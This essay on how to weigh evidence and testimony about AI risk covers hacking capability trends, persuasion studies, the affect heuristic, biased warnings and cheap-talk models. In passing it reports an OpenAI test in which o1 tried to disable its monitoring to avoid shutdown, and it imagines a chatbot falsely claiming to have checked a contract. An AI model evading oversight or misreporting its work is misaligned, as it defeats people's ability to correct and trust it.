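
Hacking offers the clearest evidence that the same skills make AI both useful and dangerous. To find a security flaw, a person or a model has to read a program, work out how it will handle unexpected input, and run tests to check. Programmers do much the same when they fix a bug.

In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, tracked the length of the hacking tasks that models can complete on their own, measured by how long each task would take a human expert. The newest models did better than the earlier trend had predicted. The Institute also looked at a similar measure, from the research group METR, that mostly covers ordinary software work. It calculated that the length of task that models complete 80% of the time was doubling every 4.2 months, or growing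 about sevenfold a year. Models were therefore improving at programming and hacking at the same time, as the common-cause argument predicts. Some of the improvement in hacking could also come from companies training models specifically for security work. A test is also easier than a real attack on a bank, which has staff watching for intruders.

In biology, the evidence so far is more reassuring. Hong and colleagues (February 2026) tested whether AI helps beginners with laboratory work relevant to dangerous biology. They randomly assigned 153 people to a group that could use AI models or a group that had only the internet. In the AI group, 5.2% completed all the tasks, compared with 6.6% in the internet group. The difference was not statistically significant.

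Those percentages are 4 people out of 77 and 5 out of 76. With so few successes, the trial would probably have missed the effect even if AI had doubled a beginner's chances. It also used models from mid-2025, which companies have since replaced with more capable ones. Its results are weak evidence of how much AI could help an expert.

The trial nevertheless casts doubt on the assumption that a model with extensive knowledge of biology can turn a beginner into a competent biologist. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that a biological attack also takes materials, equipment and practical skill that people do not get from reading. But a well-meaning beginner would have got just as little help with the same laboratory work, so the trial is not an example of AI being useful without being dangerous. The result suggests that practical obstacles can limit the benefits and harms together, which fits the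 idea that both depend on the same skills.

With persuasion, the useful skill is hard to separate from the dangerous one. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg and colleagues, June 2026), a preprint by researchers at the AI Security Institute and Oxford, reported that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. That skill would be useful to both a charity and a swindler. Because the study compares AI with people, it cannot show whether persuasion improves along with a model's other abilities.

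Hackenburg and colleagues' result also casts doubt on Narayanan and Kapoor's 2025 prediction that AI would not be able to meaningfully outperform trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interest. But people who give to a good cause may be glad they did, so a donation is not necessarily against the donor's interest, and the prediction could still be right. Persuading someone in an experiment is also easier than changing an election. AI as Normal Technology noted in September 2025 that the election manipulation many people had expected from AI had not materialised.

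### Why sales and user numbers are poor measures of ability

Many people judge AI by its usage or revenue, which depend on a lot besides what the models can do. For example, OpenAI offered ChatGPT users "thinking" models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. According to AI as Normal Technology, fewer than 1% of users used them on any given day almost a year after their release. For most of that year, anyone who judged AI's ability by what people used would have missed these models. Use rose dramatically when OpenAI released GPT-5, which chose the type of model automatically.

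User numbers can also make adoption look deeper than it is. A majority of American doctors told the American Medical Association that they use AI, but that figure includes using it to type up dictated notes. Only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before.

More recent figures from companies show a gap between using AI and profiting from it. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026) found that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. The share of companies reporting any effect on their earnings stayed at 37%. The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (August 2026) reported that the share of American firms of all sizes using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months. At the rate the AI Security Institute calculated,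 the length of the software tasks a model can complete would have almost quadrupled over eight months.

Even firms that use AI heavily may gain less from it than they expect. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (September 2026) describes research by Demirer, Musolff and Yang showing that AI increased coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match. Writing code is only part of making software, and somebody still has to decide what to build, check that it works and find people who want it.

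OpenAI's revenue was running at over $40 billion a year in August 2026, up from more than $20 billion in 2025, according to The Business Times. But revenue depends on prices, marketing and how many people need the product, so doubling it does not mean the models became twice as capable.

Disappointing profits are weak evidence that AI is harmless, because they may result from companies struggling to reorganise their work around it. A hacker can use AI to break into one of those companies without any such reorganisation.

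### Can overhyped AI be dangerous?

Some people dismiss the danger because they think AI is mostly hype. If the models really are much weaker than their makers claim, some disasters are less likely, especially those that would take a superintelligence. But "hype" can also mean that investors are paying too much for AI companies, and we can learn little about the technology from that. The internet kept spreading after investors lost fortunes on internet companies in 2000.

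In December 2024, the technology journalist Casey Newton divided AI's critics into two camps in his Platformer article *The phony comforts of AI skepticism*. One camp believes that AI "is fake and sucks", and the other, which includes Newton, believes that it is real and dangerous. As evidence that AI was real, he cited ChatGPT's 300 million weekly users and the quarter of a trillion dollars that technology companies planned to spend on AI infrastructure the next year. By "real" he meant a genuine innovation that would probably support a large and profitable industry. The figures are reasonable evidence for that, but not for the claim that AI is dangerous.

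Newton cited separate evidence for the danger. In a test, OpenAI led its o1 model to believe that people were monitoring it and would shut it down, and in 5% of cases the model tried to disable the monitoring. Amazon's head of security also reported that attempted attacks on the company had risen from about 100 million a day to 750 million within six or seven months. The o1 test is more informative about AI's behaviour, although Newton noted that OpenAI had left the model free to be devious. Amazon's figure is a count of attempts and does not by itself show how many involved AI or succeeded.

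Newton associated the first camp with Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology and neural science at New York University. Marcus rejected this in *Hard-forked! Casey Newton’s distorted portrait of Gary Marcus and AI skepticism*. He thought language models were wildly overrated but already dangerous, because a program with no regard for facts can still produce propaganda and deepfakes. He expected human-level AI eventually, though not soon. He was willing to bet a lot on progress slowing down, but not "the entire species", and he wanted governments to prepare even if there was only a 5% chance that he was wrong.

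In *Weighing in on Casey Newton's "AI is fake and sucks" debate*, the media scholar David Karpf gave another reason an overhyped product can be dangerous, which is that people may rely on it even though it doesn't work. He distinguished such products from technologies that cause trouble because they work. His example was ShotSpotter, a system that uses microphones to tell police where someone has fired a gun. Karpf argued that its many mistakes were a bigger problem than the excessive surveillance early critics had feared. Police departments spent millions on it, and officers wasted their time and harassed innocent people, whereas only its investors would have suffered if it had failed in a laboratory.

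Baldur Bjarnason made a similar point in *The polarisation of AI discourse serves nobody except power* (2023), warning against relying on AI tools even in areas where they are fine 99% of the time. Everyone knows to check a program that gets half its answers wrong, but people soon stop checking one that is right 99 times out of 100. A hospital that used such a program for 1,000 prescriptions a day would still get about ten wrong. Making an unreliable system more useful can thus increase the harm it does, at least until it is reliable enough to deserve the trust people place in it.

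These views don't fit easily into Newton's two camps. Willison (2024) links to an essay by Benjamin Riley that sorts AI sceptics into at least nine groups. The computer scientist Cal Newport doesn't fit either camp. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, he argues that AI companies have no idea how to build a superintelligence. But he blames their obsession with building one for the reckless experiments that led to the attack on Hugging Face. He expects more cyberattacks of this kind rather than a catastrophe.

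Marcus, Karpf and Bjarnason are right that weak or unreliable AI can do serious damage. But propaganda, wrongful arrests and medical errors are far less severe than human extinction. For an unreliable system to cause a disaster on that scale, somebody would probably have to put it in charge of something extremely dangerous. That has come close to happening. Nielsen points to the Soviet Union's Dead Hand, designed to launch a nuclear counterattack automatically if an enemy killed the country's leaders.

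### How usefulness can create risk

People give more control to systems they find useful, and then struggle to take it back. Nielsen makes this point in response to the common suggestion that people could simply turn off a dangerous AI. He doubts that anyone could easily turn off Facebook or X, even if the platforms proved to do more harm than good, because so many people and powerful interests depend on them. Customers' dependence on CFCs also slowed the phase-out of those chemicals.

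*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that this kind of dependence could become an existential risk even if no AI ever rebels and no single model makes a sudden leap in capability. The paper starts from the observation that economies and governments serve people reasonably well partly because they need people. In the United States, about 60% of national income goes to workers, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. Companies need workers, and they have to offer things people want to buy. A government that depends on its citizens' taxes has a reason to keep them productive and reasonably content.

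If AI could do almost every job better and more cheaply, these incentives would weaken. A company that had people check every decision would lose business to competitors that let AI decide. Each manager could have a good reason to hand over a little more authority, even if none of them wanted humanity to lose control. Governments might come to depend on taxes from AI companies instead of workers, and would then have less reason to listen to voters. The companies could also use their growing wealth to influence politics and culture, which would make it harder to pass laws against the change.

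Kulveit and colleagues describe two outcomes. In the milder one, people stay rich through investments or government payments but gradually lose their say over what the economy is for, even though growth could look excellent throughout. In the more severe one, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until many can't afford basic necessities. The researchers think either loss of influence could become permanent, and that the worst case could end in extinction.

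This route requires AI to outperform people at nearly everything, but not to have any special skill at hacking or making weapons. Most companies have got far less than that out of AI so far. Kulveit and colleagues rely on reasoning rather than an experiment, and voters might well object long before they lost their influence. Slow adoption would also give governments time to choose which decisions a person must always make. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that such rules would last, because companies and countries that followed them would be at a disadvantage against those that did not.

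## Why people judge useful things to be safe

People tend to rate beneficial technologies as less risky. They typically see vaccines, antibiotics and X-rays as very useful and fairly safe, and cigarettes, alcohol and food additives as risky and not very useful. This is odd, because risk and benefit are different things. Useful things should, on average, be slightly riskier than useless ones, because dangerous things that have no use get banned.

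Finucane and colleagues explained the pattern with the "affect heuristic", a mental shortcut in which people judge something by whether it feels good or bad to them. Most people know little about reactors, but they know at once whether they like the idea of nuclear power. If they use that feeling to judge both its risk and its benefit, those who like it will call it safe and useful, and those who dislike it will call it dangerous and not worth having.

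Two members of the team, Ali Alhakami and Paul Slovic, had found in 1994 that people's ratings followed how much they liked a technology overall. But those people might have carefully weighed the good against the bad and given their overall verdict whichever question they were answering. The team ran two experiments to find out whether feelings were involved.

### Rating against the clock

The first experiment was based on the assumption that people in a hurry have less chance to reason and so rely more on their feelings. At the University of Western Australia, 54 psychology students rated how risky and how beneficial 23 items, from bicycles to explosives, were for Australian society. For 28 of them, a clock on the screen ran out after 5.2 seconds, and the computer then beeped until they answered. The other 26 could take as long as they liked.

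Finucane and colleagues used a correlation, a number between −1 and 1, to measure how closely the ratings of risk and benefit were related. It is negative if one rating tends to fall as the other rises, and close to 0 if the two are unrelated. They calculated it separately for each item, comparing the students with one another. If students judge by feeling, those who like mobile phones should rate them as more useful and less risky than other students do, which would make the correlation for mobile phones negative.

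The average correlation across the 23 items was −0.37 under time pressure and −0.12 without it. The correlation was more negative under time pressure for 19 of the 23 items. The largest change was for alcohol, where the correlation was −0.71 under time pressure and 0.07 without it.

The effect was smaller when the team compared each student's ratings across items. The average correlation was −0.45 with time pressure and −0.33 without it, a difference of borderline statistical significance. The time pressure was also mild, since the hurried students took about 4.4 seconds per risk rating and the others about 5.5. The experiment gives some support to the affect heuristic, but it had too few students to give more than a rough idea of how strong the heuristic is.

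### Changing one rating to move the other

The second experiment is better evidence, because it changed what people believed about a technology. More than 200 students at the University of Oregon rated the risks and benefits of nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives on 10-point scales. They then read a short text about each technology and rated the risks and benefits again. One group read that the risks were high, another that the risks were low, a third that the benefits were high and a fourth that the benefits were low. No text covered both risks and benefits.

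For example, one group read that nuclear power had a good safety record and that federal inspectors worked at every plant. Their average rating of its risk fell from 7.5 to 6.6, and their average rating of its benefit rose from 5.3 to 6.0, although they had read nothing new about its benefits.

The four kinds of text and three technologies made 12 combinations. In 10 of them, information about one quality changed the average rating of the other in the predicted direction. The exceptions were the texts describing nuclear power and food preservatives as having little benefit, which did not make students think those technologies were riskier.

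The average ratings moved as predicted, but many individual students' ratings did not. The rating that the text did not address moved as predicted in 34% of the 657 cases, moved the other way in 22% and stayed the same in 44%.

Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2022), in *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, repeated this experiment with 1,552 people in the United States and Britain, using the same texts and publishing their plans in advance. Repeating it was worthwhile because the original correlation across the 12 averages, about −0.74, had a wide confidence interval, from −0.92 to −0.30. They again found a strong negative relationship between judged risk and judged benefit. But telling people that a technology had little benefit did not change how risky they thought it was, which matches the two exceptions in the original.

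The experiments suggest that people think a technology is safer when they hear how useful it is, but they give little reason to expect that people think it is more dangerous when they hear it is useless.

The experiments do not prove that feelings cause the effect. As Efendic and colleagues point out, neither the original nor their own version established how information about one quality changes the rating of the other, and people may be using a kind of reasoning. But they found evidence that the relationship can depend on people's mood, which is easier to explain if feelings play some part.

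### Ratings of AI

The same relationship appears when people rate AI. For *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2025), Brauner, Glawe and colleagues surveyed 1,100 members of the German public and 119 academic AI experts, most of them also in Germany. Each person read 15 scenarios about what AI might do in the next ten years, drawn at random from 71, and rated how likely each was, how risky it would be for them personally and how useful it would be.

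People who gave higher average ratings for usefulness tended to give lower ones for risk, with a correlation of −0.64 among the public and −0.30 among the experts. Overall, experts saw more benefit and less risk than the public did. Some of the correlation may come from which scenarios each person happened to draw, because someone who drew mostly grim ones would rate them as riskier and less useful than someone who drew cheerful ones.

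Brauner and colleagues also compared the scenarios using the average ratings for each. The correlation was then almost the same for the public (−0.52) and the experts (−0.53). But this is weak evidence of bias, because the scenarios included AI improving people's health and criminals misusing AI, and even somebody with no feelings about AI would rate the criminal misuse as riskier and less useful.

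A fuller report on the German public, *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024), also found that older people saw more risk and less benefit in AI. People who felt better prepared to use it saw less risk and more benefit, perhaps because they liked AI more or because they knew more about it. The survey cannot separate these two explanations.

A smaller survey used the same 71 scenarios to compare 60 people from China with 52 from Germany. In *Cultural Dimensions of AI Perception*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024) found a correlation between a person's average ratings of risk and benefit of −0.50 in the Chinese group and −0.34 in the German one. The German result fell just short of statistical significance, probably because the sample was small, since the survey of 1,100 Germans found a clear relationship. The researchers recruited both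 groups through personal contacts, and most participants had a university degree, so the relationship may be stronger or weaker in the two countries as a whole.

People can also see large benefits and large risks in the same thing. On a scale from −100 to 100, the experts in the 2025 paper rated self-optimising AI 58 for usefulness and 30 for risk. That scenario resembles the recursive self-improvement that worries Pachocki and Hubinger.

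### Feeling, net judgement or knowledge

A negative correlation can also arise without feelings, because someone who is asked how risky surgery is might instead answer whether it is worth having. Researchers call this a net judgement. A patient who expects an operation to save her life might call it "not very risky" even though she knows that one patient in fifty dies from it.

Skagerlund, Forsblad and colleagues (2020), in *The Affect Heuristic and Risk Perception*, tested whether perceived risk and benefit are negatively correlated only because people rate them together. They asked young Swedish adults about 64 activities. One group rated only the risks, another only the benefits, and a third rated both. Across the activities, the correlation between risk and benefit was −0.85 in the group that rated both and −0.86 between the ratings of the other two groups. So the pattern appears even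 when each person sees only one of the questions. But people asked only about risk can still answer with a net judgement of risk and benefit, so the experiment does not entirely rule out that explanation.

It also does not rule out that people know something about the activities' actual risks and benefits. The list included vaccination and taking ecstasy, and vaccination is the safer and more beneficial of the two. Accurate ratings of such a list could easily produce a strong negative correlation between risk and benefit.

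Asking many people about a single activity avoids this problem, because the activity's real risk and benefit are much the same for everyone who rates it. The correlations are then much weaker. *Risk, Benefit, and Moderators of the Affect Heuristic* reports −0.15 for illegally sharing music and −0.20 for illegally sharing e-books, close to the −0.12 among the unhurried Australian students. At this size, people's views of the benefit account for only about 2% to 4% of the variation in how risky they think the activity is. The German public's −0.64 for AI is far stronger, but it comes from averages of 15 ratings, which are less random than single answers.

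The Oregon experiment is harder to explain by what people know, because the students changed their rating of a quality they had read nothing about. They might still have inferred the new rating from what they did read. Those who read about the benefits of nuclear power learned that it already supplied a substantial share of American electricity, and they could have taken this as a sign that the authorities considered it safe. That inference would be sensible for accidents at power plants, which have inspectors and decades of records, but much weaker for a danger that nobody has experienced.

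None of these studies tested whether people who find AI useful think it less likely to cause human extinction. One of Brauner and colleagues' 71 scenarios was that AI destroys humanity, but such quick ratings reveal little about how people judge extinction. The public rated its personal risk at 42 on a scale from −100 to 100, well below the 67 they gave to AI supervising their private lives. They almost certainly don't think being watched is worse than being killed, so many probably gave the lower rating because they thought the destruction of humanity unlikely. They also rated it as slightly less useless than AI creating valuable works of art.

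Applying the affect heuristic to existential risk is therefore an extrapolation, but a reasonable one. Finucane and colleagues expected people to rely on feelings most when a judgement is complex, and estimating the probability of human extinction is especially complex.

### A helpful chatbot and an annoying one

Suppose a chatbot helps a man sort out his late mother's pension, and he comes away feeling that the warnings about AI must be exaggerated. He has learned that the chatbot is good with forms. But he would have had the same experience even if a later model were going to escape human control, so it should hardly change his estimate of the danger.

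He can check how much the feeling affects him by imagining that the chatbot had the same abilities but had been rude to him throughout. If he would then find the warnings more believable, he is reacting to its manners, which have nothing to do with whether its successors could take over computer networks.

Suppose an illustrator dislikes chatbots because her clients now use AI instead of hiring her. She finds it easy to believe that AI will kill everyone. Her loss is real and may be a good reason to want new laws, but she would have lost the work whether or not AI could cause extinction. Her alarm may also lead her to underrate how useful AI is, since the students in Oregon who read about high risks tended to lower their ratings of the benefits.

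Some of what she dislikes could still be evidence. If she caught a chatbot claiming to have checked a contract it had never opened, she would learn something about how far people can trust it with important work. The man with the pension should take the same discovery just as seriously, however much he enjoys using his chatbot.

If the man realises that his reassurance came from a pleasant experience, he should go back to whatever he had reason to believe before. He has no new reason to be afraid, and the illustrator likewise has no new reason to think AI is safe.

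The affect heuristic is also a poor reason to dismiss someone else's opinion. Huang's confidence in AI fits the usual pattern of seeing high benefit and low risk, while Amodei's mixture of hope and fear does not. But Huang could have reached his view by studying the technology, and Amodei could be wrong for reasons unrelated to whether he likes AI.

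## How a warning from an interested source should change a belief

A warning can be false because the speaker doesn't believe it or because they are sincerely mistaken. The psychologists Alice Eagly, Wendy Wood and Shelly Chaiken named these two problems in 1978. A speaker with a reporting bias has a motive to say something other than what they believe, while one with a knowledge bias has a belief distorted by their position, training or company.

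Suppose a man who sells burglar alarms tells a customer that burglaries are rising. He may know they are falling and lie to make a sale, which is reporting bias. Or he may be honest but spend every working day with people who have just been burgled, so burglary seems more common to him than it is. This is knowledge bias, and a lie detector would not reveal it. One interest can cause both biases, since a salesman who has repeated a pitch for twenty years may come to believe it.

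Even if Hubinger and Coxon are sincerely reporting what they believe, years among colleagues who expect a superintelligence could have given them an exaggerated idea of the danger. Huang may be just as sincere, and years of selling chips to enthusiastic customers could have made him too optimistic. Expertise does not rule out such bias. Mizrahi, in *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, cites evidence that experts are vulnerable to much the same cognitive biases as novices.

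### Three warnings about an avalanche

Suppose the people in a ski village want to know whether the slope above them could bury the village this winter. Slopes like theirs turn out to be dangerous 5% of the time. Three people might warn them:

- A retired geologist has nothing to gain or lose. She warns 60% of the time if the slope is dangerous and 10% of the time if it is safe.
- A salesman of avalanche barriers profits from fear. He warns 80% of the time if the slope is dangerous and 70% of the time if it is safe.
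- The owner of the largest hotel would lose his guests. He warns 20% of the time if the slope is dangerous and 1% of the time if it is safe.

The table shows what would happen in 10,000 such villages, 500 of which have a dangerous slope.

| Speaker | Warnings in the 500 dangerous villages | Warnings in the 9,500 safe villages | Likelihood ratio | Chance of danger after a warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
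| Geologist | 300 | 950 | 6 | 24% |
| Barrier salesman | 400 | 6,650 | 1.14 | 6% |
| Hotel owner | 100 | 95 | 20 | 51% |

The salesman warns more of the endangered villages than anyone else, but his warning is almost no evidence of danger because he gives it nearly as often when the slope is safe. The hotel owner has an equally strong motive not to warn, so when he warns anyway, the villagers should take him more seriously than the geologist.

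This result depends heavily on how rarely the hotel owner raises a false alarm. Suppose he warns in 5% of the safe villages instead of 1%, perhaps because he frightens easily or has fallen out with his business partners. He would then give 475 false warnings, and the chance of danger after a warning would be only 17%, less than after a warning from the geologist. Before relying on a reluctant warning, a listener should ask what else could have led the speaker to give it.

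As with the smoke alarm, silence is evidence too. If the geologist gives no warning, the chance of danger falls from 5% to 2.3%. It falls to 3.4% if the salesman gives none, and only to 4.1% if the hotel owner gives none, because he usually keeps quiet even about dangerous slopes. The blog post *Calibrate Your Ad Response* gives the general rule that people should expect any piece of information, on average, to leave their estimates unchanged. Someone who becomes more anxious whenever the salesman calls, but never relaxes when he doesn't, will end up too anxious.

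Reassurances, unlike warnings, serve the hotel owner's interests and go against the salesman's. Suppose the hotel owner declares the slope safe 80% of the time when it is and 70% of the time when it isn't. His word should lower the villagers' estimate of the danger from 5% to only 4.4%. If the geologist declares it safe 60% of the time when it is and 10% when it isn't, her word lowers the estimate to 0.9%. The salesman would rarely tell anyone that they don't need a barrier. If he says so 20% of the time when the slope is safe and 1% when it isn't, the estimate falls to 0.3%.

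Taking the hotel owner's warnings seriously while dismissing his reassurances is therefore consistent. Whether an AI executive is more like the hotel owner or the salesman depends on what the company gains or loses from the warning, and people disagree about that.

Even a completely worthless warning leaves the estimate at 5%. The salesman's warning should lower it only if he warns more often about safe slopes than about dangerous ones, and someone selling barriers has no obvious reason to do that. Some people nevertheless treat his warning as a sign that the slope is safe.

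A message from a biased source can backfire even when the listener is rational. In *The Effect of Biased Communications On Both Trusting and Suspicious Voters*, Cohen, Redlawsk and Pierce (2013) described scenarios in which a rational voter would like a candidate more after hearing something bad about him, a reaction other researchers had sometimes put down to irrational loyalty. For example, if a rival has spent a year looking for scandals and can only complain about the candidate's haircut, there are probably no serious scandals to find. To apply this reasoning to a warning about technology, someone would need a similar reason to think that the speaker would have said something else if the danger were real.

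### When a motive counts against a claim

An ad hominem argument replies to a claim by attacking the person who made it. The philosopher Douglas Walton, who wrote several books about such arguments, thought they were often reasonable, although many people learn that they are always fallacies. Pointing out a speaker's bias is fair when listeners have to rely on the speaker's word, but it becomes a fallacy when they treat the bias as a refutation of an argument they could examine for themselves.

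Suppose the barrier salesman says, "I've seen a lot of slopes, and this one will go." The villagers have only his judgement to rely on, so it matters that he earns a commission. If he instead points to a long crack in the snow and explains why such cracks often appear before an avalanche, a villager who replies that he earns a commission hasn't addressed the crack. If the geologist then climbs up and finds it, her inspection screens off the salesman's motive, which no longer bears on whether the crack is there.

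The salesman's motive is still a good reason to check his evidence carefully and ask what he has left out. He may not have mentioned nine other slopes with similar cracks where the snow held. But even someone with a terrible motive could be right about the slope. At most, his motive takes away the villagers' reason to believe him, which leaves them with whatever other evidence they have.

Warnings about AI often mix testimony with evidence that outsiders can check. Outsiders cannot see the internal results behind Pachocki's forecast, so they have to decide how far to trust him. But they don't have to rely on companies for evidence that AI is getting better at hacking, because the UK AI Security Institute tests this itself. When Christiano called for judging developers by verifiable results, he was asking people to rely less on testimony.

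### Choosing between experts

Laypeople often can't check an expert's argument even when they have all of it in front of them. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asked how a layperson could still choose sensibly between two experts who contradict each other. He listed five kinds of evidence:

- the arguments the experts give for their own views and against each other's
- whether other experts agree with them
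- what other experts think of their competence, including their qualifications
- their interests and biases
- their track records

A layperson can learn something from an argument without being able to judge its premises. If one expert answers every objection and the other answers none, the first probably knows more about the subject. But Goldman warned against being impressed by quick and fluent answers, because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can appear better informed than they are.

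Agreement and qualifications both depend on the opinions of other experts, which are weak evidence if those experts copy one another. If a guru's thousand followers would have repeated whatever he said, their agreement adds nothing to his credibility.

If only one of two experts has a reason to lie, and a layperson has nothing else to go on, Goldman advises trusting the other. He cited a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs, which found unfavourable conclusions in 38% of the studies funded by non-profit organisations but only 5% of those funded by drug companies. This doesn't prove that the companies distorted anything, because they may mainly fund trials of drugs they expect to work. But a reader who knew nothing else about a favourable study would be right to trust it less if the drug's maker had funded it.

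Goldman was more worried about biases that a whole field shares, because outsiders can hardly detect them. Researchers who compete for funding may all come to exaggerate the strength of their evidence. A layperson who consults several of them will then hear the same exaggeration from each. This could happen among people who study the dangers of AI, whose grants depend on others taking those dangers seriously, and among engineers whose salaries depend on selling AI.

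Goldman thought that track records might be the best evidence of an expert's reliability. Few people today could say whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone there on that day can look up and see. An astronomer who keeps getting such predictions right has earned some trust, even from people who can't follow the calculations. Nobody will be around to confirm a correct prediction of human extinction, so people can only judge the forecasters by their predictions about smaller, nearer events.

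The Parliament of Australia's *Expertise and public policy* recommends that policymakers ask much the same questions when deciding whom to believe. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, a reply to Goldman and his successors, is more pessimistic. It agrees that laypeople have little hope of settling a technical dispute themselves, but argues that trying to identify the more reliable expert won't dependably lead them to a better justified view either. The objection is strongest when both experts are well qualified and both have something to gain, which is often the case with AI.

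### What cheap talk can convey

Economists use the term cheap talk for statements that the speaker loses nothing by making and that nobody can check. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) showed that a listener can sometimes learn from cheap talk even when the speaker has an interest in what the listener believes. How much the listener can learn depends on how far the speaker's interests differ from the listener's own.

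Cheap talk conveys no information if the speaker wants the same reaction whatever the truth is. *Signaling Games* (Sobel, 2007) gives the example of job applicants. If claiming to be brilliant brought a higher wage, every applicant would claim it, so employers learn nothing from the claim and pay everyone the same.

In Sobel and Crawford's model, the speaker and the listener want partly the same thing. Suppose an adviser knows how dangerous the village's slope is on a scale from 0 to 100. The villagers want their spending on protection to match the danger, so they would spend 40 if they knew the danger was 40. The adviser also wants them to spend more when the danger is greater, but always 10 more than they would, so in this case he wants them to spend 50.

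If the villagers believed any number he gave them, he would add 10 to the true one. They would realise this and subtract 10, so he would add 20, and so on. He therefore can't credibly report an exact number. But he can credibly give a vaguer report, such as whether the danger is "low" or "high". If every level of danger is equally likely, a simple rule gives the points at which one report has to change to the next:

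next point = 2 × current point − previous point + 4 × bias

With a bias of 10, the points are 0, 30 and 100, since 2 × 30 − 0 + 40 = 100. The adviser calls any danger below 30 low and any danger above 30 high. The villagers spend the middle of the range he reports, which is 15 for low and 65 for high. If the danger is exactly 30, he wants them to spend 40, which is 25 away from both amounts. If it is lower, he prefers 15 to 65 and has no reason to exaggerate, and if it is higher, he prefers 65. He therefore tells the truth in every case, although he is biased and faces no penalty for lying.

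With a bias of only 2, he could use five reports, switching from one to the next at 4, 16, 36 and 64. If his bias were 25 or more, the villagers could learn nothing from him.

The ranges get wider as the danger rises, so the adviser's alarming reports are vaguer than his reassuring ones. In the first example, "high" could mean anything from 30 to 100. Wolitzky (2024) makes the related point in *Lecture 4* that speakers who always want a bigger reaction can credibly "confess" that the true level is the lowest possible. Listeners have no reason to suspect exaggeration in that case.

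Such a speaker can also be credible when comparing two things. In an example that Wolitzky takes from the economists Archishman Chakraborty and Rick Harbaugh, a seller has two products, and a buyer wants at most one. If the seller says both are excellent, the buyer has no reason to believe him. But the seller earns the same from either, so the buyer can believe him about which is better. If the products' values to the buyer are random, this raises the chance of a sale from one half to two thirds, and both benefit. Similarly, an AI company that wants its models to seem powerful might exaggerate every danger. It could still be worth listening to on whether hacking or biological weapons is the bigger danger, as long as it doesn't care which one people fear more.

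But cheap talk can also fail between people who want exactly the same thing. If listeners ignore whatever a speaker says, the speaker has no reason to choose words carefully, and listeners are right to ignore careless words. Economists call this babbling. If the public treated every warning from an AI company as advertising, a company with a real danger to report would have little reason to describe it precisely.

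People can escape from babbling by making claims that others can check. Sobel's example is a pianist, who can prove by playing that she has at least a certain level of skill. The best pianist will gladly play. The second best then has a reason to play too, so that nobody takes her for a worse one, and the same reasoning applies to each pianist below her. Only the worst has nothing to gain by playing, so listeners can draw conclusions even about people who refuse.

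A pianist can't prove that she is no better than she sounds, because she might be playing badly on purpose. Similarly, an AI company can demonstrate that a model can break into a computer, but a failed attempt doesn't prove that it can't. So when the ability itself is the danger, a true warning is easier to demonstrate than a true reassurance.

Most real statements fall between cheap talk and perfectly checkable claims, which *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* treats as the ends of a continuum. A chief executive's forecast is almost cheap talk, but not quite, because a false one may embarrass the company later.

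### Why a biased adviser can be useful

In 1985, the political scientist Randall Calvert modelled how a rational decision-maker uses imperfect advice. He found that it can be rational to seek out advisers who lean towards one's own view, even when their advice is no easier or more pleasant to get. This challenged the common advice to leaders that they should choose neutral advisers. *When biased advice is a good thing* (Myers, 1998) drew on his argument to discuss foreign policy. If an adviser who usually favours a policy recommends against it, the leader learns that it could do serious damage, which a neutral adviser's objection could not have signalled in the same way.

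Letterie and Swank (1997), in *Learning and signalling by advisor selection*, built a simple model on Calvert's work. A project's value can be anything from −t to t, with every value equally likely, and only the adviser knows it. The adviser also has a personal leaning a, which is positive if he favours the project, and he recommends going ahead whenever the value plus a is above zero. If he recommends against the project,

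expected value of the project = (−t − a) / 2

Suppose t is 10. A neutral adviser, whose leaning is 0, objects to half of all projects, and the projects he objects to have an average value of −5. An enthusiast with a leaning of 8 objects only if the value is below −8, which happens one time in ten. The average value is then −9, so his objection is much worse news than the neutral adviser's. His approval is much weaker evidence that a project is good, because it implies an average value of only 1, compared with 5 for the neutral adviser.

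In Letterie and Swank's model, the best adviser has the same leaning as the leader, because he recommends what she would choose if she knew what he knows. If an adviser leans far enough against her, she will ignore his objections. Suppose the leader has a leaning of 3 and the adviser has one of −6. The projects he objects to have an average value of −2, but her leaning adds 3, so she still expects to gain 1 and goes ahead. If she has to win over a sceptical parliament, though, she may do better with an adviser who is more sceptical than she is, because the projects he approves have a higher average value. For an adviser with a leaning of −6, that average is 8.

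*Audi Alteram Partem* (Montanari and Nunnari, 2024) studies the choice between two sources with opposite biases. Each source reports the truth if it knows it, and otherwise reports the answer it favours. Suppose a woman is 80% sure that a used car is sound. She can ask the seller's friend, who calls it sound unless he knows it is faulty, or the seller's rival, who calls it faulty unless he knows it is sound. Each has an even chance of knowing the car's condition.

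If the friend says the car is faulty, it certainly is, but if the rival says so, there is still a 67% chance that it is sound. A woman who buys any car that is more likely sound than not would buy this one whatever the rival said, so only the friend can change her mind. As the theory predicts, when both sources were equally reliable, people in Montanari and Nunnari's experiment tended to prefer the one that leaned towards what they already believed.

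The friend is the better choice only because the woman would accept quite a large risk of a faulty car. If she would refuse any car with at least a 30% chance of a fault, the rival's warning would change her decision, because it raises that chance from 20% to 33%. Most people would want to act on a risk of extinction far below 50%, so they have more reason to listen to sources that lean towards alarm.

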